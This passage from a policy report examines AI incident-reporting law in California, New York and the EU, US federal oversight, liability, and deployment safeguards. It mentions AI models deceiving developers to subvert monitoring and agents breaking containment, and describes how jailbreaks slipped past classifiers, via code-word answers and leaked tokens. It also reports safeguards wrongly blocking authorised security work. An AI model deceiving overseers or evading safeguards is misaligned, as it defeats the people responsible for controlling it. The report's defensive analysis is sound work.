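| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | A "serious incident"; under the code, reasonable suspicion is enough |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
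| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
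| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum financial penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million in California. Both state laws penalize only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these acts for failing to.

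New York's bill was originally tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger, which Governor Hochul had wanted to replace with California's weaker terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The trigger matters because a company that must report only confirmed incidents can delay a report by taking a long time to confirm the incident.

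### Whether a capability alone triggers a report

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

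The deception case is the only one that doesn't require harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight". The oversight condition leaves a large gap, because a devastating cyberattack may fall outside the definition if criminals direct the model step by step.

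The EU's definition also depends on harm. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories must report these within five days. The reporting deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

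Applying these definitions to some likely cases gives the following results:

| What happens | California and New York | European Union, for a company that signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an unreleased model can write working exploits | No incident report | No incident report, but the finding belongs in a report due before release |
| An outsider demonstrates a universal jailbreak that nobody has misused | No incident report | No incident report, though the company may have to revise its pre-release report |
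| Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | No incident report | Report within five days |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test, and no harm follows | Report, if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no incident report |
| Criminals closely direct a model in an attack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably no incident report | Report |

Finding a dangerous capability doesn't by itself trigger any of these deadlines. That is odd in California, where the legislature found that incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. By the time an incident meets the definition, a report would usually come too late to help with that response.

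The first version of New York's bill that the State Senate passed came closer to covering such findings. It defined a safety incident as one that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. This still required an event, such as a model acting autonomously, but nobody had to be hurt. The final text dropped this definition.

### Slower routes for the same information

A government can still learn of a capability finding from a developer's routine disclosures. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a new model, though it may redact details to protect public safety or its trade secrets. A developer deploys a model, under the law, when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to partners who use the model to repair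 their own software would therefore probably count as deployment.

For models the company uses only internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the new office must approve any other schedule. Three months is a long time in this field, and the summary may also leave out abilities that are dangerous mainly in a criminal's hands, because it covers only risks from the company's own use of the model.

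A large developer can add to its own legal duties, because both states require it to follow the safety framework it publishes. If it promises in the framework to notify an agency when a model crosses a certain threshold, it can be fined for breaking that promise. Unfortunately, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

Some employees can report dangers that the company itself doesn't have to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to wait for harm to occur.

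The EU has the strongest provision for catching a capability early. Signatories to its code of practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report covers the model's characteristics, the risk assessment and the mitigations. Signatories must revise the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, which could happen after someone discovers a new ability or a serious jailbreak. The AI Office receives this material as a regulator, and the code doesn't make it responsible for warning software makers or laboratories.

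In the United States, a capability finding could once trigger a legal duty to report. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of dual-use foundation models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The order has since been revoked, and no federal rule has replaced it.

### Enforcement, and attempts to override the states

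SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check what companies report. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). The European Commission is better equipped because it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

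In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. The order also commissioned proposals for Congress, which the White House published in March 2026, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*. In them, the White House urges Congress to pre-empt state rules, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. A president can't repeal a state statute, however, and Congress hasn't passed a law that would override these two.

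Governor Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's act on 27 March 2026, after the December order, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states would accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if it were at least substantially equivalent. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) would still require companies using that option to send New York a copy of each incident report.

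### Executive Order 14409

The federal order of June 2026 takes the opposite approach to the state laws. It starts from what a model can do, before any harm, but it doesn't require the developer to report anything. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
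2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access.

The order states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. A draft proposed a 90-day review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the order's shorter period lets companies take part without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Sacks also said the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, not to every new version of a model.

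A classified threshold avoids the vague definitions that companies complained about in 2024, but developers can't work out by themselves whether their model is covered, so they have to ask the government. The threshold also applies only to cyber abilities, so a model wouldn't qualify for being able to help design a pathogen.

Separate testing agreements, also voluntary, are broader. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting the federal centre CAISI test their models for national security risks. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies supply versions with reduced safeguards, which show what a model could do after a jailbreak or theft.

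### The clearinghouse since July

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. Senator Mark Warner objected that a purely voluntary arrangement would put the banking system and national security at risk. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

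In mid-July the White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving and prioritising flaws. Gold Eagle doesn't order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The launch also left open who could take part and how long findings would stay private, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. These details matter because a list of unpatched flaws in critical software would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

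Little public evidence of results has appeared since. The sceptical experts Geller interviewed in August did think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because AI models can now produce far more reports than maintainers can handle.

### Why some people call it licensing

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. On the same day, Anthropic said that Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. In July, the administration allowed OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

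The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". A company that has just seen a competitor's product disappear from the market will find it hard to refuse a request. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its complaint isn't only partisan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto pre-approval system when Trump signed it, and treated the events of June as confirmation.

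By contrast, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out a licensing requirement but builds the test of dangerous capability that a workable mandatory system would need. Companies may also join out of self-interest. Just Security argues that industry often accepts voluntary regulation for that reason, and that this order could give both the companies and the White House more power.

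As a description of the law, "licensing" is wrong, because no statute forbids a company to release a model without permission. As a description of how companies had to behave in June and July, it is fairly accurate. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria and some way to appeal. The government finished its framework in August but still hadn't published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent.)

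This uncertainty could make developers less willing to report. If telling the government about a capability might lead to an unexplained ban, a company has a reason to describe its findings as mildly as it can. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The government could still act quickly, and developers would have a better idea of what might follow from a report.

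### Telling other AI companies

A capability that one company discovers may already exist, unnoticed, in a competitor's model. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and capabilities of concern. Unlike the incident laws, the agreement therefore covers a newly discovered capability even if nobody has misused it.

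The agreement permits sharing but gives the public no way to tell how much takes place. It covers only the Forum's members, a handful of large American companies. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models aren't part of it, nor are the software makers and gene synthesis companies that would have to build the defences.

Competition limits what members will tell one another, because a rival can benefit from learning that a capability is achievable and benefit much more from learning how a model acquired it. Competition law also makes companies careful about exchanging information on unreleased products. A warning can avoid most of these difficulties by describing the danger and the test that revealed it, but not the training method. The recipient can then run the test on its own model.

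### What liability law would ask

Even where no reporting law applies, people harmed by an attack could sue the developer for negligence. In the United States, they would generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. No American court appears to have decided such a case against a developer that knew of a dual-use capability and did nothing.

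People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from criminals. One exception applies to people whose own conduct created the risk. Another comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A developer has a much looser relationship with its millions of users than a therapist has with a patient, and it often can't identify a victim, so the argument that it created the risk seems stronger. *Tarasoff* fits better when the developer's logs show a particular user preparing an attack on a particular target.

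The duty to warn about a product after selling it is a closer match. Under the American Law Institute's widely cited formulation, a seller should warn when four conditions hold:

- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

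The conditions fit well when a model has found a flaw in a particular program, because the program's maker is easy to identify and can write a patch. They fit badly when a model has become good at attacking software in general, because the developer would have to warn nearly everyone, and most people could do little about it. A coordinator would help by giving the developer one suitable recipient for the warning. It is also unsettled whether courts will treat an AI model as a product.

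To decide what reasonable care requires, American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of that reduction. Suppose that warning a software maker costs $50,000 in staff time and lowers the chance of a $100 million attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $1 million, 20 times the cost, so staying silent would be hard to defend. Withdrawing a profitable model costs far more, and the same calculation may not require it.

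Causation is probably the hardest part for a victim to prove. The developer could argue that the attacker chose to commit the crime, although courts are less receptive to this when the company was careless precisely because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. The developer could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model. The victim may not know which model the attacker used. Many states also restrict negligence claims when an attack caused financial loss but no injury or physical damage.

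The state reporting acts don't prevent these lawsuits. SB 53 and New York's act both leave existing duties and remedies in place, though New York's creates no new right to sue and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. In Europe, revised product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim for injury and some other losses without proving negligence, but claimants must still show that the product was defective.

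The legal risk that can keep companies from answering reports can also discourage them from looking for danger. The "should have known" standard reduces the incentive not to look, since ignorance isn't a complete defence. Confidentiality also helps a little, since California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The European Commission also says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

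### What still has no recipient

In 2026, several US bodies do parts of the work that O'Brien and colleagues planned for a single coordinator. A developer can report a software flaw to the program's maker or to Gold Eagle. The NSA and CAISI can examine a model with strong cyber abilities before release if its developer cooperates. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another.

Biology has no comparable route. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI. CAISI can test a model for these risks, but testing does not alert gene synthesis companies or public health agencies. Developers also need information from government. Intelligence agencies may know what kinds of help hostile groups are looking for, while the developer knows what its model can provide, and neither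 can judge the danger well without the other's information. Hersman argues for an AI threat fusion centre to combine the two kinds of information, and cites a similar proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the 2024 plan.

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but no federal office has a clear duty to receive and act on a report from a researcher who has found a new capability without an incident. The same is true when a developer reports that its model deceived its overseers during a test, because the state definitions exclude tests designed to provoke deception.

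Many current proposals would leave this gap open. After AI agents had broken out of containment, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate. Arnold also wants governments to see more of what companies deploy internally, which could reveal a capability before it does harm. New York may be able to go further without a new law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. From January, the office could try to use that power to require a prompt report when a developer's own tests show a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

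## Restricting what a deployed model will do

A developer can restrict its own model immediately, while the people it has warned are still studying the finding. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the available restrictions and describes how a company should prepare to use them. It addresses dangers that testers miss before release and dangers that appear later, when users discover how to get more capability out of a model.

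### The 2023 toolkit

| Limit | Examples from 2023 | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Block certain people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations |
| By frequency | Cap prompts per hour, users or applications | Anthropic capped subscribers' use of Fable 5, though to manage demand, not misuse |
| By capability | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can handle at once, limit how far it can act alone | Classifiers block requests or pass them to a weaker model |
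| By use | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version, cut off outside tools | Anthropic forbids uses such as writing malware |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its machines or destroy it | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June |

All of these depend on the developer controlling access, so they are largely unenforceable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

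A company can combine these restrictions. In a hypothetical case from the 2023 framework, a company lets users send many more prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents built on its model practical for the first time. Some agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country, and others steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more tracking.

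O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages, which they adapted from cybersecurity:

1. **Prepare.** The company works out how people might misuse the model, sets thresholds for restricting it and decides who can give the order. It writes the right to restrict service into its contracts and arranges substitutes for customers who can't safely lose access.
2. **Monitor.** Staff keep testing the released model, follow usage and outside reports, and separate real incidents from false alarms.
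3. **Execute.** They contain the problem, perhaps by disabling one account, and then work on its cause. They also alert the relevant agencies and move safety-critical customers to the substitute.
4. **Recover.** The company tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring service, and looks into why it missed the problem. If it can't find a reliable repair, it keeps the model off the market.

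Someone has to be able to act at any hour. In another invented case, the chief executive is asleep when a model starts hijacking other users' requests, so the head of the security team follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking for approval.

Mistakes also do more harm with some restrictions than with others. Wrongly filtering one answer does little harm, but wrongly shutting down a model may interrupt a service that people's lives depend on. The 2023 framework therefore recommends a low threshold for imposing mild restrictions and a high one for severe ones. This helps explain why filtering has become the everyday tool.

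### How to build a classifier

Because classifiers are separate from the main model, the developer can replace them without retraining it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic built its first ones, which block questions about weapons:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
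2. A model without refusal training generates questions and answers of both kinds.
3. The developer varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks.
4. Staff add harmless questions from contractors, which reduces false alarms.
5. They train two further models on this collection, one to check what the user sends and one to check the answer.

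The answer classifier runs while the main model is writing. After each token (a word or part of one), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user keeps any text already shown, so even a short delay can let harmful text through. During one test, a software fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as the classifier.

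Checking requests and answers separately left a gap, because attackers could get the model to answer in code words. If the user's question gives "food flavourings" another meaning, an answer about food flavourings still looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers, so they put a check that needs much less computing in front of it.

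That check is a linear probe. As the main model works, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

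final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm at this stage only leads to a second check.

The probe was harder to train than to run, because two answers can open with the same harmless sentence and only one of them go on to something dangerous. A simple training rule would teach the probe that the shared sentence is 50% likely to be harmful, so Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't cut off an answer.

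Developers can use the same process to update the classifier. When someone reports a jailbreak, they can describe the technique to the model that generates attacks, add the new examples to the training data and retrain the classifier. If the report shows a kind of harm that the constitution doesn't cover, staff write a new rule first. After retraining, they have to check what else the new version blocks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier retrained after the Amazon report in June blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

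### Four kinds of cyber request

Questions about nerve agents rarely resemble anyone's ordinary work, but questions about breaking into software often do. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an attack from security software | Block |
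| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

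The categories depend on how much a request helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic's prohibited category includes some things that defenders regularly do, such as testing whether an intruder could evade their detection software, because attackers gain much more from them. A classifier can't tell from the text of a high-risk request whether the target system's owner has agreed to it, so developers offer some vetted users a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

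The "large fraction" of low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks falls within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which to start blocking. If the developer sets this threshold at the point where requests become dangerous, small scoring errors can let dangerous requests through. Anthropic sets the threshold lower, so that a request must look clearly safe to pass, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

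The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. If a jailbreak made every request look slightly safer than it is, some dangerous requests would get through without a margin, whereas with a wide one, the requests that got through would mostly be harmless ones that Anthropic had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic considers the jailbreaks of Fable 5 that people had reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. The drawback is that the margin blocks some legitimate requests every day, whether or not anyone is attacking.

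When the system blocks a request to Fable 5, it tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. At launch this was always Claude Opus 4.8, but biology requests now go to Opus 5. O'Brien and colleagues suggested moving most users back to the previous model during an emergency, and Fable 5 does something similar one request at a time.

### How well the classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier safeguard in 2025. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would answer ten weapons questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. They tested the more practical version against automated attacks, and it refused over 95% of them, compared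 with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The strong result against human attackers therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with the tolerable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a bounty programme in which testers found one universal jailbreak.

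Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, again on weapons questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

| Design | Added computing cost, with the older design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
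| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The other gains are less certain. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older design in the same table. The 87% fall that Anthropic advertises compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, whereas they would have found three or four at the old rate. This suggests that the new design is more robust, but the difference could be partly luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort,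 found universal jailbreaks in the design with a small classifier in front.

Attackers who bypass a model's safeguards may also get worse answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a determined attacker could find one that degrades the answers less.

None of these percentages apply to Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which have to tell apart requests that look much more alike. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct triggers as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as one. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, as well as cybersecurity. An external bounty programme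 for the cyber classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made progress towards one in a short testing window.

Results for other developers vary greatly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' leading models for FAR.AI in July, using 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts put together. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one field, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

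| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

An attacker refused by Fable 5 can therefore try Grok, so widening Fable's margin achieves little wherever Grok can give the same help. Timm and colleagues argue that the weaker developers could prevent these failures with methods their competitors already use and have published. A newer model isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but did no better in the other four fields.

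The zeros in the table are only partly reassuring, because Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses. People who adapt their attacks have had more success. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In December 2025, the UK government said that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

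No known safeguard stops every jailbreak, and Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible". It says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### What a small error rate does to defenders

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

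| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (9,999,900) | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Harmful requests are so rare that the harmless ones blocked by mistake far outnumber them. Even with a lower false-alarm rate of 0.05%, as in Anthropic's latest weapons classifier, it would still block about 5,000 of every 10 million harmless requests.

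Whether losing 50,000 requests is justified depends on the harm that the other 99 would have done. The loss is plainly justified if one of them would have led to a pandemic, but probably not if most would have produced exploits that attackers could get from another model.

The mistakes also fall unevenly. A request for a cake recipe will almost never trigger a cyber classifier, but a request to check a login system for weaknesses often will. Suppose defenders send 100,000 of the 10 million requests and account for half of the wrongly blocked ones. The classifier then wrongly blocks 25,000 of their requests, or a quarter, but only about one in 400 of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate can therefore be very low even when the classifier makes the model much less useful to the people who fix software.

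When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US found that routine terms, such as the standard label for a known software flaw, frequently triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. DCOD's *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026), drawing on press reports, describes blocks on writing an ordinary encryption function and on submitting the address of a technical blog post. In ACS's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reports that Fable 5 handed every turn of a realistic, authorised break-in test to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly counted this as a success for the safeguard, which it was, but it also meant that an authorised tester couldn't use Fable 5 for the test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the system switched models in every case on one programming benchmark,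 so outside testers couldn't measure Fable 5 properly.

Anthropic has loosened the restrictions twice since then. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives in the September version, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60%, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. The public still can't use the model for penetration testing or writing exploits. Anthropic appears to have started with broader restrictions than it needed and narrowed them as it learned, which is reasonable when the first mistake could be serious.

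### Monitoring after the fact

A 1% miss rate is worse than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

In practice, repeated attempts to get past a classifier aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks one wording tends to block similar ones. Repeated attempts still help the attacker, but they also produce a series of blocked requests that no ordinary user would make, which can be seen if someone has kept records.

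This is the main reason for the retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and that espionage or extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to store nothing. Automated systems search the records for patterns. Staff can't read the records by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in controlled cases, such as when the automated systems flag possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

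When the records point to an attacker, the developer can ban the account. O'Brien and colleagues noted that OpenAI was already blocking some internet addresses in 2023. But a banned attacker can open another account or use somebody else's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some recent misuse involved login details stolen from business customers. A mistaken ban is also much worse for a defender than a mistaken block. In the example above, a company that banned everyone with a blocked request would mostly be banning innocent people. Even many blocked requests may come from a security tester, who can trigger the classifier many times a day. A ban therefore needs better evidence than blocked requests alone, such as a long series of disguised variations on one forbidden request.

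Developers can also share threat reports that describe attackers' methods and targets, so that other companies can check their own records for the same signs. These reports can help even when banning an attacker fails, since an attacker who switches to another company's services may use the same methods there. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its reports before publishing them.

Retaining prompts reduces privacy. A bank's prompts may contain its customers' records, and a law firm's may contain privileged material that outsiders aren't allowed to read. DCOD reports that Microsoft restricted its use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule, and some independent evaluators kept their private test questions away from the model for the same reason. Thieves could also steal the stored prompts.

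Anthropic's answer, announced in September 2026, is to let business customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the data for misuse, but they send their warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. The arrangement works well if someone steals a bank's login details, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the warnings. Anthropic therefore still needs to know who a customer is before offering these terms.

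The new system is reaching customers in stages. In the meantime, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and its successors with no data retention. The classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but without stored prompts, Anthropic can't connect attempts that an intruder has spread over several weeks.

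## Withdrawing a model or holding back its release

A developer that doesn't trust its filters can withdraw a model or decide not to release it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In June, it withdrew two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. The US government had ordered it to stop foreigners from using the models, and it had to withdraw them because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

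### Nineteen days offline

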